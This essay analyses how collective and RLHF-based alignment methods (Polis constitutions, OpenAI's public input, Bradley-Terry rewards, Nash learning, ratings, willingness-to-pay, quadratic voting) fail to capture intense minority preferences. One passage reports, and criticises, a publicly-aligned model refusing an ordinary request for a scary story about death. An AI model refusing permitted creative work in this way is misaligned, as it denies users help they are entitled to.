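Huang and colleagues compared this Public model with a Standard model they had trained the same way on Anthropic's constitution. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful. The Standard model rated 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant.

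The Public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. The improvement was especially large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the public principle on accessibility may explain this. If so, an equal vote helped a minority with high stakes because most other people were sympathetic. That is encouraging, but BBQ doesn't test whether the model writes answers that a blind person's screen reader can handle. A sighted participant could sincerely agree that AI should be accessible and still prefer answers with diagrams.

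The Public model was less representative than the Standard model on OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with Americans' answers to opinion polls. It scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group. Huang and colleagues think it scored lower because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably due to its constitution's emphasis on impartiality, and people answering polls seldom decline. The drop was about the same from very liberal to very conservative, so it isn't evidence that one side outvoted the other.

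None of these tests measures whether the model followed its constitution, or how much anyone gained or lost from it. One of the researchers' examples is more informative about intensity. When asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model began one and the Public model refused. The researchers link the refusal to the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". At least 72% of each cluster had to agree with that principle for it to make the list. Many of those people may have been thinking of menacing robots, not objecting to ghost stories. A horror writer would lose a useful tool so that others could feel mildly reassured. This is a single exchange, from prompts the researchers chose to bring out differences, but it has the same structure as the 80/20 example.

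### Was the process majoritarian?

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", because principles that most participants chose would govern the model even when people who disagreed with them used it. As evidence, Caputo cites statements in the published Polis report where the two clusters disagreed and the majority won. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, say group-aware consensus helps protect against the tyranny of the majority.

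Caputo's charge is wrong as a description of how statements got onto the list. A statement supported by everyone in a cluster of 80 and no one in a cluster of 20 has a large majority but scores zero. Caputo names two statements that divided the clusters. One would have had the AI prioritise marginalised communities, and the other would have put the common good above individual preferences or rights. Neither is among the 75 principles, and nor is a rival statement that put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. A majority may have supported such statements, but majority support wasn't enough to get them into the constitution.

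A majority that opposes a statement always gets its way, however, because it can block the statement as easily as a minority can. This matters most to people who need a positive protection, like those in cluster A who would each gain 10. Caputo is also right that the finished principles bind people who voted against them. The ten scattered objectors have to live with a rule that could hurt them far more than it helps everyone else.

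The designers' claim therefore holds for a minority that votes together on many questions and wants to stop something. This protects against one kind of majority tyranny, in which the same group loses repeatedly. The protection doesn't extend to people scattered across the clusters, or to those who need the majority's active support. It also doesn't ensure that total utility rises, since a cluster can block a rule that would barely harm it.

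Huang and colleagues find the low level of disagreement reassuring, and think it makes groups less likely to reject the result. They measured it with an index that is 1 when votes split evenly between "agree" and "disagree" and 0 when everyone is on the same side. The median was 0.25, which means a split of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passes. That is a high level of agreement, but the index doesn't distinguish between slight reservations and intense objections among the other 12.5%.

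Caputo suggests letting people set the values of the AI they use themselves. This would help the horror writer, whose stories need not affect anyone else, but it wouldn't help people who are harmed by what others do with an AI.

### OpenAI's search for shared preferences

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different way OpenAI tried to bring the public into its Model Spec. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom lived in the United States. Participants ranked possible responses to requests rather than voting on principles. Each person saw between 5 and 20 requests on subjects where the ideal response is debatable, ranked four responses to each, and explained the ranking.

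OpenAI had an AI model read the Model Spec and rank the same responses. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

A ranking contains more information than a single vote, but it is ordinal, so it doesn't show whether the gap between two responses is small or large. Participants also explained their choices in writing and scored written criteria for judging the responses. Both could record strength of feeling, but the 80% figure uses only the rankings.

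An average can also hide a group that the specification serves badly. If 95% of people agreed with the AI's rankings 82% of the time and the other 5% agreed only 42% of the time, the average would still be 80%.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes to its specification. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the crowd's. This method favours changes that please many people. Suppose one draft moves the ranking of a response towards what 60 people in 100 slightly prefer and away from what the other 40 want. Another fixes a serious problem for five people and makes no difference to anyone else. The first has a net gain of 20 people in agreement and the second a net gain of five, so the first looks better even if it does much less good.

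In the other method, a researcher read through the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model then checked whether people's written explanations supported them. OpenAI reports that the researcher noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. Few users are suicidal at any given moment, but their lives may be at risk. A careful reader can take those stakes into account without a numerical measure of intensity. OpenAI adds that the method won't work as well with more participants.

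Both methods served a project that focused on preferences "shared across the crowd". OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements matter and that sometimes no single default will satisfy everyone, but leaves these disagreements to future research. Focusing on shared preferences is sensible for a first attempt, since changes that most people want are easier to defend. But it excludes strong minority preferences, where intensity matters most. Polis's score had a similar effect because it put contested statements at the bottom of the list.

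Participants also judged each response in isolation. They could say whether they wanted the model to write erotica, for example, without having to consider children's safety. Some who favoured a permissive response might have changed their minds if they had known how it could harm other people.

OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. They considered risks that the survey couldn't reveal, such as whether a more permissive rule would let someone manipulate people on a large scale. High stakes for a few people can therefore affect the outcome at this stage, but only if the staff notice them. The company didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

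The survey let the public influence the Model Spec but not vote on it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to gather public feedback, and the company's staff still approve the text. The same is true of the comments OpenAI invited on its October 2026 update. Anthropic's Public model was a research experiment, and Claude at the time used a constitution curated by Anthropic's employees. An employee who reads a blind user's comment can give it far more weight than one vote in a thousand, or ignore it.

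## How much intensity survives when many people's choices train one model?

When developers train a model directly on people's choices, a formula combines the answers, and no employee decides how much each one should count. Developers can fit a separate model to each person and average the models, or fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons at once. Both methods keep some information about intensity, but each loses a different part of it.

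### Averaging one model per person

In the Moral Machine project, millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid a crash. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed inferring how much weight each participant gave to features such as the victims' ages, then averaging those weights across the population. The car would choose the outcome that scored highest under the averaged weights.

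In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out how often a minority would get its way under this scheme. Their model has two groups, and the members of each group share one vector. All vectors have the same length, because only a vector's direction affects what a person chooses.

Suppose 70% of people care only about how many people survive, and the other 30% only about whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The two groups' vectors are then at right angles. If the difference between two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction, the groups disagree on half of all comparisons. The average, 0.7 of the majority's vector plus 0.3 of the minority's, lies about 23° from the majority's vector. The minority's share of the disputed decisions is that angle divided by the 90° between the groups, or about 26%.

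| Angle between the groups | Minority's share, equal lengths | Minority's share if its vector is three times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 30% | 56% |
| 90° | 26% | 58% |
| 170° | 4% | 82% |

With equal lengths, the minority gets less than its share of the population, and almost nothing when the groups are nearly opposed. (The 30% in the top row is 29.6% before rounding.)

Averaging does preserve one kind of intensity, since a person's stronger preferences count for more than her weaker ones. If the car settled each case by majority vote, the minority would lose every disputed case. With averaged vectors, the minority wins those where the gap between its scores for the two outcomes is more than 7/3 times the majority's gap. But when the two groups' vectors point in nearly opposite directions, a case that matters a lot to one group matters about as much to the other, so the minority rarely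 wins.

Averaging equal-length vectors loses information about how strongly one person cares compared with another. Suppose the minority cares three times as much and its vector is three times as long. When the two groups' vectors are at right angles, the minority then wins about 58% of disputed decisions. Because the scores are sums, the averaged vector always gives the higher score to the outcome with the higher total utility. If the vectors are normalised to equal length, nearly a third of disputed decisions go against total utility. But an organiser who sees only choices has no evidence for making one vector longer, just as Dana's and Eli's choices gave no evidence of whose utilities to multiply by ten.

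### When groups exaggerate

These figures assume that people report their preferences truthfully. Feffer and colleagues also treated the two groups as players in a game, each free to report any vector of the standard length. They proved that the majority can always find a report that makes the average match its true preferences. So if the game has a stable outcome, in which neither group could do better by changing its report alone, the majority wins every disputed decision.

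In the right-angle example, the minority's best report is its true vector. The majority reports a vector about 25° from its true one, on the side away from the minority. This cancels the minority's influence, so its share falls from 26% to zero. If the minority is 30% of the population and the groups' true vectors are more than about 155° apart, there is no stable outcome of this kind, because one group always has a reason to change its report.

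Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members can get this result without coordinating, as long as each knows the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. People who answer a survey once seldom know either, so the figures for truthful answers are probably the better guide to a one-off survey. The strategic result matters more if an organiser publishes the average and then repeats the survey.

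Two alternatives remove individuals' incentive to exaggerate, but neither recovers intensity. Taking the median of each weight separately gives the majority everything in this model, even when everyone is truthful. Random dictatorship picks one person by lot and uses that person's vector for everybody. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule under which nobody gains by lying. But the 30% minority has a 30% chance of prevailing however much it cares, and a developer who draws only once gives everyone a model with a single person's values.

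### A current case: donor hearts

Researchers are now using normalised averages on more practical questions. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of a system for allocating donor hearts. Each result consisted of six numbers, such as the average years of life gained and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list. After asking each person about 40 questions, the researchers estimated that person's weights on the six objectives, then averaged the weights across people.

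The mean weight was 0.37 for years of life gained and 0.10 for transplants to patients who are hard to match because of their blood type or antibodies. The weight for these transplants had a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few respondents must have cared about them far more than the rest did, relative to their other objectives.

Zilberstein and colleagues note that this kind of averaging requires a common normalisation. They describe giving all vectors the same geometric length, and mention making each person's weights add up to 1 as an alternative. Neither rule gives extra influence to a respondent who needs a heart, but the choice between them can matter a good deal. Suppose one respondent puts all her weight on a single objective and another divides his evenly among all six. If weights must add up to 1, her objective gets 58% of the total weight in the average. If vectors must have equal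 length, it gets 41%, because his evenly spread vector is shorter and has to be stretched.

Averaging the weights is easier to defend here than in a vote on people's own interests, because the respondents were judging what the system should achieve for patients in general. It may also have made little difference to the main result. In simulations, a policy trained on the averaged weights did better than the current US policy on five of the six objectives and worse only on the distance hearts travel, so many other sets of weights would favour it too. The trained policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current policy. Both percentages are calculated using the averaged weights, so they don't measure whether those weights were fair to the respondents.

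### One reward model for everyone

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually combines everyone's comparisons before fitting anything. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists ratings and written critiques among the other kinds of feedback that developers can use, but the standard method uses only choices between two responses. It fits them with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response x gets a reward r(x), and

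probability of choosing a over b = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If a's reward is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, it is 95%. The developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

The rewards mostly measure how many people chose each response, even though they look like cardinal data. If 80 of 100 people choose a over b, the best-fitting gap in reward is 1.39, whether the 80 adore a or barely notice the difference. In effect, the formula treats a divided public as one person who picks a four times in five. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling many people's comparisons doesn't produce a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on which pairs they saw and how the developer fitted the model. The same is true of direct preference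 optimisation, a popular method that trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model.

With more than two responses, the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards put them in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores each option by the share of its comparisons that it wins. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, credit this observation to Siththaranjan and colleagues. According to An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, the rewards follow this order even when the designers don't mean to adopt any particular voting rule.

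The Borda count can appear to reward intensity because it counts how many places apart people rank two responses. Suppose 60 people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A, and that every pair comes up equally often. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. B gets 40 of 100 choices against A and all 100 against C, so it wins 70%. The reward model therefore prefers B, although most people prefer A. But a place in a ranking isn't a unit of utility, so the 60 may care far more about the one place by which they rank A above B than the 40 care about the two places by which they rank B above A. A would have won if the developer had never included C, which everyone likes less than B.

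### What noisy choices reveal

People don't always choose the response they prefer, and how inconsistent they are gives some information about the intensity of their preferences. A person's choices range from almost random when they are nearly indifferent to almost always the same when they have a great deal at stake. Gölz and colleagues represent this by giving each person their own Bradley-Terry model, in which that person's utilities replace the rewards.

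In the earlier example, eighty people like the rule and twenty oppose it. We now also assume that a person chooses her favourite of two options 73% of the time when their utilities differ by 1.

| Gain to each of the eighty | Loss to each of the twenty | Share of choices for the rule | Change in total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63.9% | +60 |
| 1 | 6 | 58.5% | −40 |
| 1 | 600 | 58.5% | −11,920 |
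| 0.1 | 6 | 42.0% | −112 |

If everyone chose without error, 80% of choices would favour the rule in every row. With noise the share is much lower, because the eighty often choose against the rule. But when the loss to each of the twenty rises from 6 to 600, the share changes by only about 0.05 percentage points. At a loss of 6 the twenty already choose against the rule more than 99% of the time, so that rate can barely rise when the loss is larger.

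Noisy choices are therefore much better at revealing that a majority hardly cares than that a minority cares enormously. If 20 of 100 people always choose against a rule, they defeat it when the other 80 choose it less than 62.5% of the time. If only five always choose against it, they defeat it only when the other 95 choose it less than about 52.6% of the time, which is close to choosing at random.

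The argument also assumes that people's errors depend on how much they care. That seems doubtful for the vote on formatting. A sighted user may gain almost nothing from a neat table but still notice it at once and pick it every time. Her choices would look like those of someone with strong feelings, and a careless worker with a lot at stake would look indifferent. Consistency may depend as much on how easy two responses are to tell apart, or how carefully someone reads, as on how much the difference matters to them.

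Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same saturation as a problem of how people are weighted. They consider people whose utilities are weighted sums of a response's features, and show that a standard reward model estimates a weighted average of those people's utilities when the differences between responses follow a bell curve. Each person's weight depends on how variable their choices are. For a given pair, that variability is the probability of choosing one response multiplied by the probability of choosing the other. It is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random, 0.09 for someone who picks the same response nine times in ten, and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same response 99 times in a hundred.

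Under the standard method, a person's influence on the result levels off as her preferences grow more intense. If her typical utility gap is 1, tripling all her utilities raises her influence by about two thirds. Tripling them again raises it by only about 14% more, and after that it hardly changes. Aouad and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the people who care most drop out altogether in the limit, because the formula multiplies their shrinking weight by their growing utilities. For very determined people, the standard method works much like normalised averaging, which counts the relative strengths of a person's preferences but fixes their overall size.

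As a remedy, the same paper proposes fitting the model only to which response more people choose, ignoring the size of the margin. This ranks responses correctly by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulation with AI stand-ins for real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% to 8%. But an intense minority breaks the symmetry assumption, because a large group with mild feelings on one side and a small group with strong feelings on the other make the distribution lopsided. In the table above, the method would still adopt the rule in the second and third rows.

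### How much average utility can fall

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, a worst-case ratio also used for voting rules. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and use a number β, called the temperature, for how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. When β is higher, choices are more consistent and so reveal less about intensity.

| β | How often people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit on distortion for RLHF |
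|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The third column assumes one comparison per person and a large number of possible responses. It holds even if the developer has unlimited comparisons, because collecting more of them doesn't recover the information each one leaves out. The last column applies when training can move the model any distance from its starting point.

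To prove that no method can do better, Gölz and colleagues construct a public whose choices hide the best option. Set β at 5. About 20% of people get utility 1 from option a and nothing from any other option. The remaining 80% get nothing from a and 0.1 from each of the others. When a is up against any other option, the minority chooses it 99.3% of the time and the majority 37.8% of the time. Together they choose it in half of all cases:

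0.199 × 0.993 + 0.801 × 0.378 ≈ 0.5

Any other pair also splits evenly, since everyone is indifferent between the two. Every win rate is therefore one half. Swapping the options' names would leave the data unchanged, so a developer can only guess which option is a. With a hundred options, the guess is right one time in a hundred. Yet a's average utility is about 0.199, about 2.5 times that of any other option, which is about 0.080.

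This happens because the probability curve flattens as preferences get stronger. At β = 5, a very small preference moves the probability of a choice by 1.25 per unit of utility, while a preference of the maximum size moves it by only 0.49 per unit. The ratio is 2.53, the same as the bound, so weak preferences get up to two and a half times as much influence per unit as the strongest ones.

A developer who asks each person several questions, and keeps track of who gave which answers, could in principle do better. In this example, one fifth of the people would choose option a nearly every time they saw it, which would reveal the minority. But most methods discard that pattern. Gölz and colleagues prove that, however many comparisons each person makes, the same bound applies to any method that is unlikely to choose an option that loses to every other option head to head. RLHF and its best-known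 rival are both methods of this kind.

### Nash learning

The alternative is Nash learning from human feedback. Instead of giving each response a reward, it looks for a policy, meaning a set of probabilities for giving each response, that no other policy would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries. Its distortion is the lowest that any method can guarantee, 2.53 at β = 5.

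That guarantee concerns average utility and doesn't give minorities a share of the outcome. If the minority in the example shrinks from 19.9% to 19%, people choose response a in about 49.5% of comparisons with each alternative. Nash learning then never gives response a, though that response still has more than twice the average utility of any alternative.

RLHF can do much worse than Nash learning because developers limit how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. Suppose there are three responses and β is again 5. Most people get 0.2 from a, nothing from b and 1 from c. A minority of 2.3% get 1 from b and nothing from a or c. The people giving feedback see c in almost every comparison, but the original model hardly ever produces it. Training therefore can't make c common, so the choice is effectively between a and b.

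Both a and b lose badly to c. The majority chooses a over c 1.8% of the time and b over c 0.7% of the time, so these comparisons barely show its preference for a over b. The minority's few votes for b are enough to give b the higher reward. RLHF then produces b, which is worth 0.023 on average, instead of a, which is worth about 0.195. In this case an intense minority gets far too much weight. Nash learning avoids the mistake because it uses the direct comparisons between a and b, in which people choose a about 71% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β in such cases, and that it has no upper limit if the developer chooses the pairs in certain correlated ways.

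All of these are worst cases, with utilities chosen to make a method fail. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measured distortion on actual ratings. It treated 3,369 people's scores for four coffees as utilities and gave each method one comparison per person. People in this test always chose the coffee they had scored higher, so the theory gave no guarantee. Nash learning still had an average distortion of only 1.28 for whichever of six overlapping groups fared worst. The figure was 1.36 on ratings that an AI model produced while playing different characters.

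Those numbers are reassuring about everyday tastes, but they are weaker evidence about intense minorities. Brodkey and colleagues formed the coffee groups by traits such as age and having children, and few people have much at stake in which coffee they get. They also kept every policy close to an even mix, so none could serve one coffee more than about 73% of the time, which limits how badly any policy can do. Even so, Nash learning raised average utility while making several groups worse off than if everyone had been served the four coffees at random. The random mix had a worst-group distortion of 1.12. Brodkey and colleagues' own method, which lets the policy depend on which groups a person belongs to, reduced this to 1.08.

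### Conflicting tastes

A single reward model also has trouble when groups want incompatible things, whether or not one group cares more than the others. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another wanted detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third liked formal, technical answers of intermediate length. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts.

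The researchers fitted one reward model to all the comparisons, then used an algorithm to sort the comparisons into three clusters and fitted a separate model to each.

| Group | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| "Minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Other "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The percentages show how often the reward model agreed with a group's choices. A single model agreed less than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing, both overall and for two of the groups. Using separate models reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

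Gopinadh and colleagues interpret this as majorities dominating minorities, but their design doesn't test that well because their three groups were equal in size, and "majority" and "minority" were just labels for the clusters. The simulated raters also had no stakes, so the experiment can't show whether a group that cares more loses more. It does show that one set of rewards can't satisfy both people who want 25 words and people who want 75, a conflict that a user setting would resolve. The study didn't use its reward models to train an assistant, so we don't know how much of the gap would reach users.

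### Changing who counts

Even one person, one vote takes extra work in this kind of training. If one worker labels 500 pairs and another labels 50, a standard reward model is fitted to ten times as much data from the first. The pool may also contain too many young people or graduates. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) corrects both problems with sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies.

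The researchers started with 1,394 people from the PRISM survey and set quotas to match the adult population of the United States on seven traits, including age, religion and education. In one version, a lottery selected 145 people who met the quotas, and they trained a language model only on those people's choices. In the other, they kept everyone and weighted each person by the probability that the lottery would select them. Both versions divide each person's influence among all the comparisons that person made, a principle that Sana and colleagues call "one person, one voice".

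An AI judge ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions against the 75 public principles from Collective Constitutional AI. The model trained on the panel of 145 beat the model trained on the whole unweighted pool in 61.8% of comparisons. The weighted version beat the unweighted one in 52.0%, a small but statistically significant advantage.

These weights correct the mix of people counted, regardless of how much anyone cares. A person from an underrepresented category gets a larger weight on every question, including those she doesn't care about. Disability isn't among the seven traits, so being blind doesn't affect a rater's weight.

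PRISM participants scored the responses they saw, which gives some evidence of intensity. Sana and colleagues turned any difference in scores into a plain preference for the higher-scoring response. Suppose one person scores two answers 95 and 5, and another scores them 50 and 51. Their choices become opposite labels, which cancel if the two people have equal weights and made the same number of comparisons.

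Sana and colleagues mention that a higher threshold could screen out small differences in scores, which may be noise. Each person's stronger preferences would then count for more within their share, but the share would stay the same size. Their test also couldn't have detected any benefit from counting intensity, because the principles they used as a standard came from a vote that recorded only whether people agreed.

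## Can people be asked how strongly they care?

Participants in the PRISM survey scored the responses they read, but Sana and colleagues used only which response scored higher. An organiser could instead use the scores themselves, ask people how much money an improvement is worth to them, or give everyone the same number of votes to divide among many questions. Researchers have tried all three in experiments on how AI models should behave.

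### Ratings

The roughly 1,000 people who ranked responses to debatable requests in OpenAI's 2025 survey also rated criteria for those responses. OpenAI released the ratings in January 2026, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how they were collected. After ranking four responses to a request, each participant saw six criteria that a response might meet and rated each one from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether the participant thought a response should meet or avoid the criterion, and the size showed how much they cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. After AI classifiers removed unusable entries, such as "+1" and "I like this", 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria remained.

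A response earns a contribution from every criterion it meets:

contribution = mean rating × fourth root of the number of raters

The sum of these contributions, divided by the highest sum possible for that request, is the response's score.

Suppose ten people rate a criterion, seven at −2 and three at +9. In a show of hands, they would reject it by seven to three. But the ratings add up to 13, so the mean is +1.3, and a response that meets the criterion gains about 2.3 points. The minority wins because it cares more, which is what a utilitarian would want if the ratings are accurate.

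The fourth root is meant to give more weight to criteria that more people have rated, but the extra weight is small. If 16 people give a criterion a mean rating of 3, or 48 points in total, it contributes 3 × 2 = 6. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 9, it contributes 9, so each of that person's points counts eight times as much as a point from one of the 16.

Only the person who wrote in a criterion rated it. Each request has about 15 criteria on average, so if everyone who saw a request was shown the same six, about nine of the fifteen have a single rating. People who wrote in criteria therefore gained considerable influence. Their effort is some sign of caring, but it also depends on how easily a person writes, and a blind participant might have found the form hard to use. Other raters might have agreed with the written-in criteria or objected strongly. Showing those criteria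 to more participants, as Polis does with statements, would have settled this better than any choice of root.

Ratings also limit how strong a preference people can report. In the vote on formatting, if the 95 sighted users give the diagrams +1 and the five blind users give them −10, the total is +45 and the diagrams win. The diagrams lower total utility only if each blind user loses more than 19 times what each sighted user gains, but a scale of whole numbers from −10 to 10 can't express a ratio above ten to one. The scale works for the 80/20 example, where ratings of +1 and −6 give a mean of −0.4, but not for very small groups with very large losses.

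Hitzig and colleagues use each person's ratings without rescaling them to a common size. This keeps differences in how strongly people care, along with differences in how freely they use the ends of the scale.

### How the core version drops intensity again

A list of 15 criteria often contains contradictions, so Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, CoVal-core. With the help of an AI model, they reworded all the criteria so that higher ratings were always better and merged those with the same meaning. For each request, they then kept up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. About 95% of requests ended up with four.

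Intensity helps a criterion get onto this list but has no effect afterwards. A response's score is the share of the listed criteria it meets, so a criterion with a mean of 9 counts the same as one with a mean of 4. For example, one request is for advice on how to adopt a child from Guatemala with forged documents and bribes. The four criteria are that the response gives no instructions for forgery, explains the legal and ethical risks, does not treat bribery as normal, and recommends an expert in Guatemalan adoption law. OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat refused to help but met only two of the four, so it scored 50%. A response that explained how to forge the papers but met the other three criteria would score 75%.

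Criteria that people disagree on tend to drop out. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, participants' suggestions included explaining the Islamic context and avoiding religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects participants' dominant views. They also write that the choice of formula affects how sensitive a score is to strong preferences held by a few people, and that no single formula is correct.

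They tested both versions on 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey. For each of up to 20 requests from a set of 140, each person ranked the crowd's top response from the original survey and two new rewrites of it. The response with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings into a single order for each request, the full version predicted 75% of the pairs correctly and the core version 76%.

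The test couldn't have detected any harm from dropping the intensities. Its standard is an order based on average positions in rankings, much like a Borda count, so it doesn't record how much anyone cared. All three responses were also versions of the crowd's earlier favourite, so it's unlikely that any was disastrous for a minority. A better test would ask the people who gave a criterion 9 or 10 whether they were satisfied with the responses that scored highest.

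### Willingness to pay

A rating of 5 need not mean five times as much as a rating of 1. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use money instead of ratings, because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar. They begin by proving that choices between responses can't be enough.

Suppose model A gives the right dose of a medicine and writes a dull poem, while model B gives a wrong dose and writes a lively poem. A hospital and a poetry magazine would both mark the right dose and the lively poem as better. Yet the hospital would prefer model A, and the magazine might prefer model B. A training method that uses only these identical labels must pick the same model for both, so one of them gets the model it likes less. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that no method based on ordinal comparisons can always find the model a developer likes best, however many comparisons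 it has.

Training can improve the fit for some cases while worsening it for others. When researchers followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimisation, a popular method that doesn't use a separate reward model, the fit worsened for 27 of them, although the average improved. The method had no information about which cases mattered more.

To collect that information, Whitfill and Slocum hired five people to label more than 25,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, the labeller chose the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it over the other. Nobody paid. The labellers reported that this took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing. One of the higher amounts was 6.34, for replacing a bare error code with a proper answer to a question about data structures. One of the lower amounts was 0.13, for a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family".

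In the most direct test, labellers compared whole models that differed on only three requests, so they could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts they stated favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 92% of the time.

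The results from training a full language model were weaker. On new examples, both versions picked the preferred response only slightly more often than chance.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, all examples equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred response, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response where the difference is substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
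| Preferred response where the difference is style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum interpret these figures as a shift of effort from small improvements to important ones. That interpretation fits the pattern, and we would expect such a shift if the amounts contain real information. But the model lost 11 percentage points on style to gain about two on substance, so the evidence that people would like it better overall comes mainly from the smaller experiment.

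### Whose money?

Whitfill and Slocum did not design their method to compare one person with another. They say in a footnote that they aim to satisfy one preference, the developer's, rather than combine many people's. To put the five labellers on a common scale, they divide each person's figures by how widely those figures vary. If one labeller states $2, $4 and $6 for three improvements and another states $20, $40 and $60, their data are identical after this step.

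Under this method, a labeller who cares far more about medical answers than about poems will have more influence on how the model is trained to give medical answers. But someone who cares ten times as much as the other labellers about everything will have no more influence than they do. Whitfill and Slocum justify the division with a proof that multiplying a preference by a constant doesn't change it. That is true of one person's preferences, but dividing several people's figures by different constants changes their sum, just as multiplying Eli's utilities by ten changed which format was best for him and Dana.

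The raw amounts depend on wealth, which is a good reason to rescale them. Suppose a well-paid sighted user would pay $20 for neater tables, and a blind user living on benefits would pay $5 for answers she can read. Adding up dollars favours the tables. But if a dollar is worth ten times as much to her, her $5 represents two and a half times as much utility as his $20. Dividing each person's figures by their spread would correct for this if wealth were the only reason people's amounts differed. But it would also shrink the amounts of someone with an average income who depends on the assistant more than others do. An organiser can't tell from the figures alone whether the rescaling is removing differences in wealth or in how much people depend on the assistant.

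For some of the labels, Whitfill and Slocum tried another unit, setting the value of a reference improvement to 1 and asking what other improvements were worth relative to it. This avoids measuring in money, and it could also allow comparisons between people if the organiser chose a reference that plausibly matters about equally to everyone, such as being spared an hour of pain. Somebody would have to defend that choice, as Fleurbaey and Zuber defend matching people's scales at the poverty line.

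### Buying votes

People can rate something 10, or name a sum that nobody will collect, without paying anything, but quadratic voting makes them pay to express a strong preference. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) describes a scheme in which people buy votes for or against a proposal, and the side with more votes wins. The price is the square of the number of votes a person buys, so one vote costs 1 and six cost 36. Posner and Weyl recommend the scheme over older remedies for majority tyranny, such as supermajority rules and rights that judges enforce, which they say cause problems such as gridlock or corruption.

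The square is there for a reason. Suppose a voter would gain u if her side wins and thinks that each vote she buys raises its chance of winning by p. The expected benefit of v votes is then p × u × v. She should keep buying until the next vote costs as much as it is worth. With a price of v², the cost of a little more voting is 2v, so she stops when

2v = p × u, which means v = p × u / 2

If p is the same for everyone, each person buys votes in proportion to what they have at stake. In the 80/20 example, each of the twenty buys six votes for every one bought by each of the eighty. The rule then fails by 120 to 80, just as it would if an organiser could see the stakes and weight the votes directly. If each of the twenty would lose only 3, the rule passes by 80 to 60, which is also the right result.

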